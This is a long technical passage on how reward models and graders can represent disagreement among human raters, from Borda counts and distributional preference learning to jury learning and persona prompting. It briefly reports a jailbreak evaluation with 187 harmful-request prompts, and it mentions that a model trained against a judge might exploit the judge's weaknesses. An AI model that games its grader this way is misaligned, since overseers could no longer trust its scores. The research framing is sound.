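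No rule can recover average ratings from comparisons alone. Suppose every rater gives paper A a 5. If half the raters give paper B an 8 and the other half give it a 4, B has the higher average, 6. If they give it a 6 and a 2 instead, B has the lower average, 4. Half the raters prefer each paper in both cases, so the comparisons are the same.

The average is not obviously better than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to converting each rater's scores into percentiles of that rater's own scores and then averaging them, so a strict rater has as much influence as a lenient one and nobody gains by exaggerating. In the example with P and Q, the 40% decide the average because they use the whole scale. That is right if P's assumption is fatal, but wrong if these raters just like extreme marks. However, under the Borda count a rater can help a favoured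 paper by ranking its main rival below papers that the rater thinks are worse.

The two methods agree when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, because Bradley-Terry training then ranks items by average score. Errors from inattention may roughly meet this condition, but disagreements between schools of thought do not, since the schools split over some papers and agree on others.

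Researchers now treat the theorem as part of a larger pattern. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), describes training losses in general as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. A developer who merges several raters' comparisons has chosen a voting rule, intentionally or not.

### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's school or the question the rater had in mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning to detect it. A model trained this way still learns from comparisons, but it predicts a distribution of scores for each item. Later reward models that predict distributions grew out of this work.

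In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The model can learn σ because contested items have unusual records of wins and losses. Take two papers with a mean of 5, one with σ = 0.5 and one with σ = 3. Against a weak paper with mean 2 and σ = 0.5, the first paper wins practically every time and the second only 84% of the time. Against an excellent paper with mean 8, the first almost always loses, while the second wins 16% of the time. Surprising results in both directions push the estimate of σ up.

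The categorical version gives probabilities to n evenly spaced scores u_1 to u_n, so it can represent two peaks. Its loss is

−log Σ_i Σ_j p(u_i | a) · p(u_j | b) · w_ij

where w_ij is 1 if u_i is greater than u_j, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that a score drawn for a beats a score drawn for b.

The same rater judges both items in a comparison, but both versions draw the two scores independently, as if different people had judged them. This matters when raters belong to different schools. Suppose one school gives two experimental papers a 9 and an 8, and an equally large school gives them a 4 and a 3. Every rater prefers the first paper, but a categorical model with the right distributions would predict that only 75% do, and a mean-and-variance model with the right means and variances, 61%. To fit the unanimous comparisons, training has to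 make the distributions narrower or move them further apart. The method is therefore likely to understate a split between schools if raters mostly compare works of the same kind, a problem that scores for individual works avoid.

To measure how much hidden context there is in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

Like the intraclass correlation in the study of the three psychiatrists, r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items. The rest comes from hidden context. For P and Q, the variance of the two means is 2.25 and the average variance within a paper is 6.24, so r² is 0.27. Careless raters and opposed schools both lower r², so we can't tell from a low value what the hidden context is.

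### An experiment with two hidden questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. For some pairs, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for others the less harmful one. In the combined data, the criterion raters used for each pair is hidden context.

The original data were unsuitable because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half, so a model could infer from the request which question the rater had answered. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the other question. A similar problem would arise if interpretability researchers rated only interpretability papers. The grader could infer from a paper's topic who had rated it, and would predict those specialists' opinion rather than the spread across the field. Assigning works to raters at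 random prevents this.

With the relabelled data, r² was lowest when the two questions were combined:

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop is clear in both versions, but the r² values mean little on their own, because 0.53 appears both for combined data and for data with a single question. A builder who wants to use r² on alignment ratings needs a baseline from the same kind of model, such as the r² for raters who all belong to one school.

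The second test used 187 jailbreak prompts, requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often a model scored the harmful one higher. They also tried replacing the mean score with the 1% quantile, the value below which 1% of the predicted distribution lies. For a bell curve this is μ − 2.33σ, so it penalises items with a wide spread.

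| Model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

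One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean score than the refusal because the answer was more helpful, but it also gave the answer a higher variance. The refusal came out ahead when the responses were ranked by the 1% quantile of their scores instead of the mean.

The categorical model improved more convincingly than the mean-and-variance model. It preferred 25 harmful answers when it used the low quantile, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The mean-and-variance model preferred 38, but the nine-prompt difference from the ordinary model may be due to chance, and the model also lost some accuracy on helpfulness. Both new models did worse than the ordinary one when they used the mean, so the benefit came from using the spread. A low quantile suits this task because a refusal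 is usually acceptable, but using it to choose research would penalize every divisive paper, including those whose critics are wrong.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

A grader should be able to report that experts differ by about two points, but it cannot learn this from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean-and-variance model's predictions stay the same if we add the same number to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, if two papers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the first wins 76% of the time, and it wins just as often if the means are 20 and 10 and the standard deviations are 10. The value of r² also stays the same under both changes because it is a ratio of variances, but a standard deviation estimated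 from comparisons alone cannot be interpreted in points.

Their solution is to add anchors, two fixed quality thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, and to record for individual items whether the quality is above each one. If a share q₁ of judgments puts an item above the lower threshold and a share q₂ puts it above the upper one, the mean and standard deviation follow. With z₁ and z₂ as the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂,

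σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)
μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

Suppose 80% of experts would rate a paper above 4, and 30% would rate it above 7. Then z₁ = 0.84 and z₂ = −0.52, so σ is 3/1.37 = 2.2 and μ is 5.8. If instead 99% would rate it above 4 and 1% above 7, σ is 0.6.

Fang and colleagues trained models on comparisons that several annotators had labeled, using the share who preferred each answer as the target. They added the anchors through a second loss. The table shows how often models built on Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The three anchored variants differ in the source of their anchor labels.

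| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bell curve without anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Bell curve with anchors | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

Without anchors, predicting a variance brought no clear benefit, and the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation, and most of the benefit remained with only half of the anchor labels. But on a benchmark of human preferences, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored lower than the plain Bradley-Terry model (58.2% vs. 59.3%).

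It is hard to tell whether the gains came from the anchors fixing the scale, because the anchor labels also gave the models extra information. The labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as judge, so the anchored models learned from a strong AI's opinion of each answer, which the other models never received. A Bradley-Terry model with the same information might have improved too. The labels also contain no human disagreement. Each source gave an answer one overall score, and the thresholds turned that score into two yes-or-no labels.

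Human anchors are easy to get for alignment research. An expert who gives a paper a 6 has already placed it above 4 and below 7. Anyone who collects only comparisons could also ask experts two questions about each work, such as whether it deserves publication and whether it is among the best in its area. The experts must understand these thresholds the same way, or a difference in standards would look like a disagreement about the work.

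### Predictions with more than one peak

A bell curve has only one peak, so even with the right mean and variance it can describe a divided panel badly. The invented deception paper from the first section received the scores 8, 7, 8, 3, 2 and 3. A bell curve with their mean and variance, spread over the digits from 0 to 9, puts its highest probability on 5, a score nobody gave. Its cross-entropy with the actual scores is 2.30, hardly better than giving all ten digits the same probability. A prediction that matched the distribution of scores exactly would get 1.33.

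Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid choosing a shape in advance. They adapt diffusion, a method best known for generating images, to produce scores:

1. During training, the program mixes a real score with a random amount of noise.
2. A small network receives the noisy score, the noise level and a language model's encoding of the text, and learns to predict the noise.
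3. To grade a new text, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, until a score is left.
4. It does this from 32 random starting points, and the 32 results form the predicted distribution.

The predicted ratings can form several peaks because the network removes noise gradually. If texts like this one have received either 8s or 3s, a slightly noisy value of 7 probably started as an 8, so the network moves it up. It moves a 4 down towards 3, so few results end up in between.

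Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to test whether the peaks correspond to human disagreement. In this dataset, several people rated the same chatbot answers from 0 to 4, and their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers. The table compares the model with a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every answer. Lower numbers are better.

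| Attribute and measure of distance | Diffusion model | Same prediction for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness, L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness, L1 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the real distribution. The other two compare the probabilities of each rating, regardless of how far apart the ratings are. For correctness, the model did worse than the baseline on both of these, so it tended to find the right part of the scale without matching how the ratings were split.

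The model predicted separate peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. The signal is weak, though, because ratings differed by two or more points for 43% of all answers, and these figures imply a share of only about 53% among answers where the model predicted separate peaks.

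Part of the reason may be the training data. Of the 569,000 examples, about 240,000 came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by an AI. A model can learn from such data that similar texts receive different scores, but this variation is not disagreement between people. A second variant was trained only on comparisons, which had no real scores, so Wang and colleagues gave every preferred answer one made-up score and every rejected answer another, one point apart. The distance between that variant's peaks therefore does not measure how far apart the raters were.

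The sampling method also distorts the shares. At each step, the program predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and multiplies the difference by seven. This technique, called guidance, exaggerates the text's influence on the score. It raised accuracy on a benchmark from 57.6% to 65.6%, but the 32 results no longer follow the distribution the network learned. If a quarter of them land near 3, we can't conclude that a quarter of raters would give a 3.

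The diffusion model was no better than a bell-curve model as an ordinary scorer, averaging 66.2 across the benchmarks against 66.1, but its spread was useful for finding unreliable decisions. When Wang and colleagues set aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions, accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 percentage points on questions with checkable answers and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on another benchmark. Subtracting part of the standard deviation from each mean score helped by at most 0.4 points.

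They did not compare the model with a categorical one on the disagreement data. For ratings from 0 to 9, a categorical model seems the better starting point, because ten probabilities can describe any split on that scale. Diffusion may be more useful when raters score several qualities at once, because each result is a complete set of scores. The results could show, for example, that the experts who think a paper unimportant still consider it correct. A table of every combination of ten scores on seven qualities would need ten million probabilities.

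### A judge trained on one expert's ratings

The model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is also categorical, but it learns from scores for individual critiques, so it needs neither comparisons nor anchors. It grades without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers can train it on the ratings alone. Experts would find it much harder to write example reasoning for every critique than to give a number.

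The grader's errors were measured with the ranking error defined in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. If an expert gave two critiques of the same position 0.9 and 0.4, a grader that reverses their order gets an error of 0.5, one that rates them equally gets 0.25, and one with the right order gets 0. The final figure averages these errors over the pairs for each position and then over positions. On the first version of LMCA, random scores had an error of 0.173.

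Skipping the reasoning cost the untrained Qwen model little. Its error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it, while for Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 0.065 and 0.050. The main experiments showed the training examples to Qwen three times. A later test on one of the five divisions of the data went through them twelve times and did much better:

| Qwen 3.6-27B on unseen critiques | English | Mandarin translation |
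|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Trained, 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Trained, 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run used fewer critiques than the shorter one (262 versus 343). It is a single test, but it suggests that a few hundred expert ratings are enough to teach a model a good deal about one expert's judgment.

It is unclear what the model learned that produced the large gains on weak critiques. In one test set, the expert rated 100 critiques 0.1 or lower. The untrained model's ratings averaged 0.72 for the 58 AI-written ones and 0.62 for the 42 human-written ones. It rated 10% of the human-written critiques, and about three times that share of the AI-written ones, 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high. One explanation is that fluent, confident writing had misled the untrained model. Another is that LMCA's creators had deliberately included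 AI-written critiques that AI judges overrated or disagreed about.

A model could also improve by learning to recognise AI-written text and mark it down. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* warns of such shortcuts, because AI-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and long ones by the dataset's creators are almost always strong. The researchers tested for this by having the critiques paraphrased. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, and it scored the paraphrased critiques very close to the originals. The results in Mandarin were less consistent, and after three passes the trained model was worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions.

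The rewriting test rules out memorised phrases, but not every shortcut. A rewritten critique still makes the same points in much the same order, so a model could mark down a type of objection that AI systems often produce without checking whether it succeeds in this case. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that cues that survive paraphrasing could explain part of the result. Its researchers also expect a model trained to score well with the judge to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though they have not yet trained one.

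The judge's spread reflects uncertainty about one expert's rating, not differences between schools. If the target curve had width σ = 1 and the expert gave an 8, the target would put 42% of the probability on 8, 26% each on 7 and 9, and less than 0.001% on 3, even if another school would have given a 3. If the trained judge does put probability on both 3 and 8, it probably cannot predict its expert's rating.

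The researchers chose bell-curve targets partly to prevent predictions with two peaks. If they had trained the model to match only the average grade, it could have produced a middling grade by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. That distribution would be absurd for a single rater but correct for a paper that splits the field completely.

### The same method with several raters

The method would need only a different target to predict a real spread. If several experts rate the same text and each rating gets its own bell curve, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the average of those curves. For the deception paper, with σ = 1, this average puts 18% of the probability on a rating of 8, 17% on 3 and only 3% on 5. The builder can base σ on the repeat ratings, which measure how much one person's scores vary. If σ is much larger than that variation, the two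 peaks will merge.

A grader may predict a spread of ratings because it is uncertain, even when the experts agree, and adding more raters per paper will not fix this. Suppose a grader cannot distinguish papers that every expert gives an 8 from papers that every expert gives a 3. If the two kinds are equally common, the prediction with the lowest loss puts half the probability on 8 and half on 3. The grader would make the same prediction for papers that divide experts evenly between 8 and 3.

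The builder could separate the two cases by training a second output to predict the gap between the scores of two randomly chosen raters of the same paper. When all raters agree on each paper, this gap is always 0, even if the grader predicts the scores poorly. When experts divide evenly between 8 and 3, the gap averages 2.5 points. Training this output requires at least two ratings per paper.

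## Training a grader to give each school's verdict

Even an accurate spread of anonymous ratings doesn't show whether the same people take the same sides from paper to paper. Suppose two schools of equal size rate three papers, and a funder can support two of the papers.

| Paper | School 1 | School 2 | Anonymous spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | Half at 8, half at 3 |
| B | 8 | 3 | Half at 8, half at 3 |
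| C | 3 | 8 | Half at 8, half at 3 |

A funder who sees only the spreads has no reason to prefer one pair to another. But School 1 would give A and B 16 points in total and School 2 would give them 6, while each school would give B and C 11. If School 1's main assumption is false, A and B will probably both fail, but a funder who chose B and C would still have C.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this point about distributional preference learning. That method learns a distribution for each item separately, so it loses what they call "persistent annotator identity". They think the loss matters when a system makes a sequence of related choices, but not when it judges single outputs. They seem right about sequences, which anyone planning a research programme has to deal with. But the loss seems to matter for a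 single paper too, because the spread hides whether the schools disagree, as the deception and confusing papers showed.

### How jury learning works

Jury learning is the closest existing method to a grader that gives each school's verdict. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* for judging the toxicity of comments. Their data contain 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each of the 17,280 raters rated at least 20 comments and gave their gender, race, political affiliation and other characteristics.

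The program reaches a verdict on a new comment in five steps:

1. A language model turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
2. The program looks up an embedding for a particular rater and one for each group that the rater belongs to. These start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.
3. A neural network combines the embeddings and predicts the score that this rater would give. It can learn, for example, that one group reacts strongly to one kind of comment.
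4. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing the jurors, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts each one's score and averages the scores.
5. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages.

The network resembles film recommendation systems, which also predict one person's rating from the ratings of many others. A film service can use a film's existing ratings, but a new comment has none, so the network must predict from the text. When one rater has given few ratings, the group embeddings let the network use ratings from similar people. The rater embedding records how that person differs from the groups.

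The last step, called a median of means, reduces the effect of a few badly predicted jurors. It does not help if the program mispredicts most of them in the same direction. The 100 averages also show how much the verdict depends on which jurors were drawn. If 85 of the juries call a comment toxic and 15 do not, the user knows that another jury of the same composition could have decided differently.

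Gordon and colleagues also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k its number of seats on the new jury, and s_k its predicted score. The program solves

minimise Σ_k (p_k − p*_k)²

subject to Σ_k p*_k = 12, and Σ_k p*_k · s_k / 12 falling on the other side of the threshold

The same search works for research. Suppose a journal accepts papers that average more than 5, and a jury has six seats for each school in the deception example. With school means of 7.7 and 2.7, the jury's average is 5.2 and the paper gets in. Moving one seat from the other school to the sceptics lowers the average to 4.8, and the paper is rejected. If the schools had given the paper 8 and 6, it would get in however the seats were divided.

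### What the juries changed

The table gives the average distance between predicted and real ratings, in points on the scale from 0 to 4. The standard classifier makes one prediction per comment for all raters. The version in the middle column uses each rater's groups but not the rater's identity.

| Ratings to predict | Standard classifier | Groups only | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, whole test set | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
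| Individuals who fit the juries that moderators designed | 1.05 | – | 0.62 |
| Average of ten raters | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |

The standard classifier necessarily predicts individuals badly, because no single number can match five people who disagree. More surprisingly, predicting ten people separately and averaging the results worked better than predicting the average directly (last row), because a small panel's average depends a good deal on who is on it.

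The moderators came from a study in which 18 people who run online communities designed juries for a hypothetical platform. Gordon and colleagues could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the raters behind the original labels, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, they changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments, with two raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% about the others.

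The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing the jurors. Gordon and colleagues compared the juries' verdicts with those of the standard classifier, which is also a different and less accurate model. Some verdicts might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. The study also can't show that the new verdicts were better, only that they followed the moderators' choice of whom to ask.

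### Why it predicts people and not groups

A simpler program could predict one score for each group. Gordon and colleagues rejected this because it risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of attributing a group's average to its members. It would also hide how much the members of a group disagree with each other. Their results support the decision, since information about the raters' groups reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, while information about the individual raters reduced it to 0.61.

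A rater's school of thought may predict their ratings of research better than race or gender predicts ratings of comments, because a school consists of beliefs about the research itself. Nobody has measured this. Predicting each individual's ratings first is safe whether or not it is true, because the builder can then average the predictions for a school's members and report how much they differ.

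Small schools weaken some of the method's protections, however. If a school has only three raters and three seats, every draw produces the same jury. Ten raters allow many different juries, but all are drawn from the same ten people. Agreement between these juries shows that the verdict doesn't depend much on which of the ten are drawn, but not that members of the school who never rated anything would agree.

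Predicting individuals also creates a privacy problem. Gordon and colleagues worry that an attacker could recover raters' private characteristics from the data. If the raters are twenty alignment researchers, people who know them might identify one from a few answers. The grader could then be used to predict that rater's opinion of a paper the rater had never read. The builder should ask raters for consent to predict their individual opinions, and publish only the schools' verdicts.

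### Learning from twenty experts

In the modest dataset costed earlier, 20 researchers, ten from each of two schools, together rate 175 short texts. They give 1,400 ratings, or 70 each, not counting repeat ratings. The raters in the toxicity data gave only about 31 ratings each, but there were enough of them to produce about 538,000 in total. The designs that follow differ in how they would deal with having only 20 raters.

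| Design | What it learns about each rater | Data in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Rater embeddings | A list of numbers, 32 in jury learning | 17,280 raters with at least 20 ratings each |
| Separate output per rater | A complete set of output parameters | 3 to 18 raters per dataset |
| Mixture of prototypes | A weight for each prototype | 10,000 simulated raters per group, with 75 to 1,000 answers each |
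| Past ratings in the prompt | Nothing permanent | 4 raters with about 350 to 400 ratings each |
| Description of a school | Nothing | No ratings needed |

Rater embeddings work because a large crowd contains many similar people. Xu and Jurgens single them out as the design that can handle thousands of raters with few ratings each. In a panel of twenty, an expert with an unusual combination of views may have no similar colleague whose ratings would help predict theirs. Training would also have to set 640 numbers for the raters alone, which could let the grader memorise the ratings instead of learning what the raters have in common. The builder could reduce each embedding to two numbers, one for strictness and one for the expert's position between the schools.

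Modeling raters as distinct but related does seem to help when they are judging arguments. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) compares designs that merge all raters, keep them completely separate, or relate them to each other as recommender systems do. The tasks were to judge how concrete an argument is and whether its conclusion is valid and novel. The designs that relate raters to each other predicted individual raters' labels up to 43% better than a model trained on majority labels. That figure is the largest improvement, and majority labels are a weak baseline for predicting individuals, but the task is unusually close to grading research.

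### One output per rater or per school

In the design with separate outputs, one shared network reads the text, and each rater has a small classifier, called a head, that predicts their label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) applied this design to hate speech and emotions. The model predicted individual raters' labels better than one trained on majority labels, and it predicted the majority label just as well. Differences between the heads' predictions were also a better sign of disagreement among the raters than traditional measures of a model's uncertainty.

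Each head learns only from its own expert's ratings. With 70 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9, an expert will have used some scores only two or three times, so a head could do fairly well by predicting that expert's usual score for everything.

More ratings per person do not guarantee success. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier for each rater and combined their votes. On a hate speech dataset with 18 raters, who had each given roughly 4,800 ratings, the combined votes were right 91.5% of the time, but their F1 score, which weights hateful and harmless posts equally, was 47.8%. A program that calls every post harmless would get exactly these two figures. One of the models trained on majority labels had the same scores, so the problem was probably that training rewarded the classifiers for ignoring a rare label, rather than that each rater had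 a separate classifier.

In the same study, a single model trained on soft labels matched the spread of human answers better than the separate classifiers in all eight comparisons. The separate classifiers were at a disadvantage because their votes were meant to produce a majority label. Still, a builder who needs only the spread of answers, and not who gave each one, has little reason to train a head for every rater.

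Giving each school its own head is a compromise between training on majority votes and training one model per rater. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree and trains on each group's labels. This predicted labels better than either alternative, and it needs fewer models than training one per rater. In the twenty-expert dataset, each school's head would have 700 ratings of the 175 texts. That looks workable, since the judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* learned a good deal about one expert from only 262 critiques. A head that learns to predict the distribution of its school's ratings can also report disagreement within the school. But it treats the school as a fixed group, so it doesn't represent raters who belong partly to both schools well.

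### Raters as mixtures

Mixture models can represent such a rater. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that everyone has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Each rater's ideal point a_i is a weighted average of K prototypes p_k that all raters share:

a_i = Σ_k w_ik · p_k

The weights w_ik are never negative and add up to 1 for each rater. In a simplified example, papers lie on a line from 0 (pure theory) to 10 (pure experiment), with prototypes at 2 and 9. A rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point of 6.9, so they would prefer a paper at 8 to one at 4. In the real method, training also determines how the items are arranged, usually in more than one dimension.

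With two prototypes, the model has to learn only one number per rater, which suits a small panel. To add a new rater, the builder keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates the new rater's weights from a few comparisons.

Learning the prototypes is the hard part. PAL learned them almost perfectly in simulations with 10,000 people per group and enough answers from each person. Chen and colleagues warn that with too little data per person, allowing for different preferences can make predictions worse than assuming everyone is alike. With ten experts per school, a prototype could easily reflect the habits of two or three prolific or eccentric raters.

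The results were also much weaker on real people than on simulated ones. On human comparisons of text summaries, the model predicted 59.3% of choices correctly with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the organisers had given raters a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the organisers often enough. The explanation is plausible, and alignment datasets could have the same problem. If the organisers train raters until they agree, no later method can recover the schools from the labels.

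Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have a different way of finding groups without labels. They look for models that are Pareto-optimal, which here means that each satisfies some comparison that the rival models get wrong. Their program works as follows:

1. It creates a set of random candidate models.
2. It puts all the raters' comparisons in a random order and goes through them, discarding the candidates that get each one wrong. If all remaining candidates get a comparison wrong, it keeps them all and moves on.
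3. It keeps the winner and repeats the process with new random orders until it has a full set of winners.
4. It makes small random changes to the winners and starts again with them.

If comparisons from one school come first, a candidate that fits that school survives, so different orders produce models for different schools. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best model for each group is Pareto-optimal, but the proof assumes noiseless ratings and groups whose members rank everything identically. Neither assumption holds for alignment researchers. A careless answer near the start of the order can eliminate the model that fits a school best, and a panel of twenty provides few other ratings to correct the mistake. The surviving models also aren't labeled by school, so someone still has to work out which school each one represents.

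### Showing the model a rater's past judgments

A language model can also predict a rater's scores from examples in its prompt, as Ignatev and colleagues did. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) gave a 12-billion-parameter model as many of a rater's earlier ratings as would fit in the prompt, followed by a new item. They used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible score as the predicted distribution for that rater.

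One of their datasets was the paraphrase dataset that four experts scored from −5 to +5. The predictions were off by an average of 1.2 points with about 35 examples in the prompt, and by 2.2 with one example. Leaving out the rater's age, gender, nationality and education made almost no difference. Raters' answers on earlier items were therefore far more useful than their demographic details.

Sorensen and Choi also trained the model on similar tasks and on each dataset. The training helped on the larger datasets, but on the two with four raters it did not significantly improve on the untrained model. A builder with twenty experts could therefore start with a strong existing model and skip the training. However, the test sets for those two datasets had only 50 items each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

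It is less clear whether the prompt should include the raters' written reasons. Ignatev and colleagues tested three models, each with two ways of choosing examples. Adding reasons brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one in four of six comparisons on judging paraphrases, but in only two of six on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Reasons may matter more for grading research, where equal scores can reflect very different objections.

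For twenty experts, the most promising design seems to be putting each expert's ratings in the prompt as examples. Seventy short texts with their ratings fit into a current model's prompt, and the grader can predict a rating for each member of a school and then average them. The main weakness is that examples show an expert's habits more clearly than their assumptions. A model may pick up that an expert rarely goes above 5 but miss that the expert makes an exception for studies that compare several sizes of model. The examples are also little help with a new kind of paper. If none of a sceptic's 70 texts proposed a formal proof of safety, the model has no direct evidence of how the sceptic would rate one.

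### Describing a school in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell a language model what a school believes and ask for the school's verdict. This requires ratings only to check the answers. There is some evidence that models can predict what academic communities think. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) gave a model only basic facts about imaginary respondents, such as their discipline and career stage. The model's answers to philosophical questions differed from those of real physicists by 8.4 percentage points on average, and from those of philosophers of science by 8.9. These are averages over a population, so they don't show that the model could predict how one physicist would answer, or how a school would judge a new paper.

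Persona descriptions sometimes have no measurable effect. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) used GPT-4o to make economic forecasts, with and without detailed descriptions of expert forecasters. Removing the descriptions changed the typical error by 0.01 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result may not transfer to research disputes, because a forecast has a right answer and the best response may be the same for every persona. Still, a builder can't assume that an elaborate description will usefully change the output.

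Schools simulated by prompting are also likely to show too little internal disagreement. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The simulated answers always varied less than the human ones. Even on attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, which the models represented unusually well, the simulated answers had at most 70% of the human variance.

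Repeating the prompt doesn't solve this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model on seven distributions, some with two peaks, and found that it gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. If a builder asks a hundred times for a sceptic's score and gets a 3 nearly every time, that isn't evidence that sceptics agree. As the title suggests, asking the model to describe the whole distribution works better.

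Xu and Jurgens add that simulated personas are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and may reproduce stereotypes. A model told to answer as a sceptic about current evidence might give every experimental paper a 2, though a real sceptic might welcome an experiment designed to find out when such evidence stops generalising. The model may also have learned a caricature of each school, because a school's opponents write many of the public descriptions of it.

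### A test with Supreme Court judges

The closest test of this approach comes from law. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can predict a US Supreme Court judge's decision from the judge's philosophy. Like alignment researchers, judges can read the same material and reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions.

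A law professor helped define 14 dimensions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and whether the constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves. A language model read each judge's past opinions and marked the judge's side on each dimension as −1 or +1, or 0 if it was unclear. The judge's profile was the average of the nonzero marks. The model then received the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, but not the judge's name, and predicted the judge's answer.

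The test had 110 cases, each with one opinion of the Court and one dissent that gave the opposite answer. Without a profile, the model gets the same input for both judges, so it is right about exactly one of them and its accuracy is always 50%. The table shows the average for ten current models.

| Answer to predict | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's | 90.9% | 82.9% |
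| The dissenter's | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models nearly always chose the Court's side, probably because they had memorized how the cases ended. With a profile, they predicted dissenters much better and the Court's authors a little worse. A meaningless profile could also have switched some answers, but overall accuracy would have stayed at 50%. The gain of 11.7 points therefore shows that the models used some of the information in the profiles.

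However, even when given a description of a judge who disagreed with the Court, the models gave the Court's answer about 59% of the time. A grader of alignment research could have the same bias. When asked for a minority school's verdict, it may lean towards the opinion that was most common in its training data, which would make the field look more united than it is.

Overall accuracy varied by model, from 51.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Profiles based only on each judge's latest clear position raised accuracy by 8.8 points, three points less than profiles that averaged over all earlier opinions.

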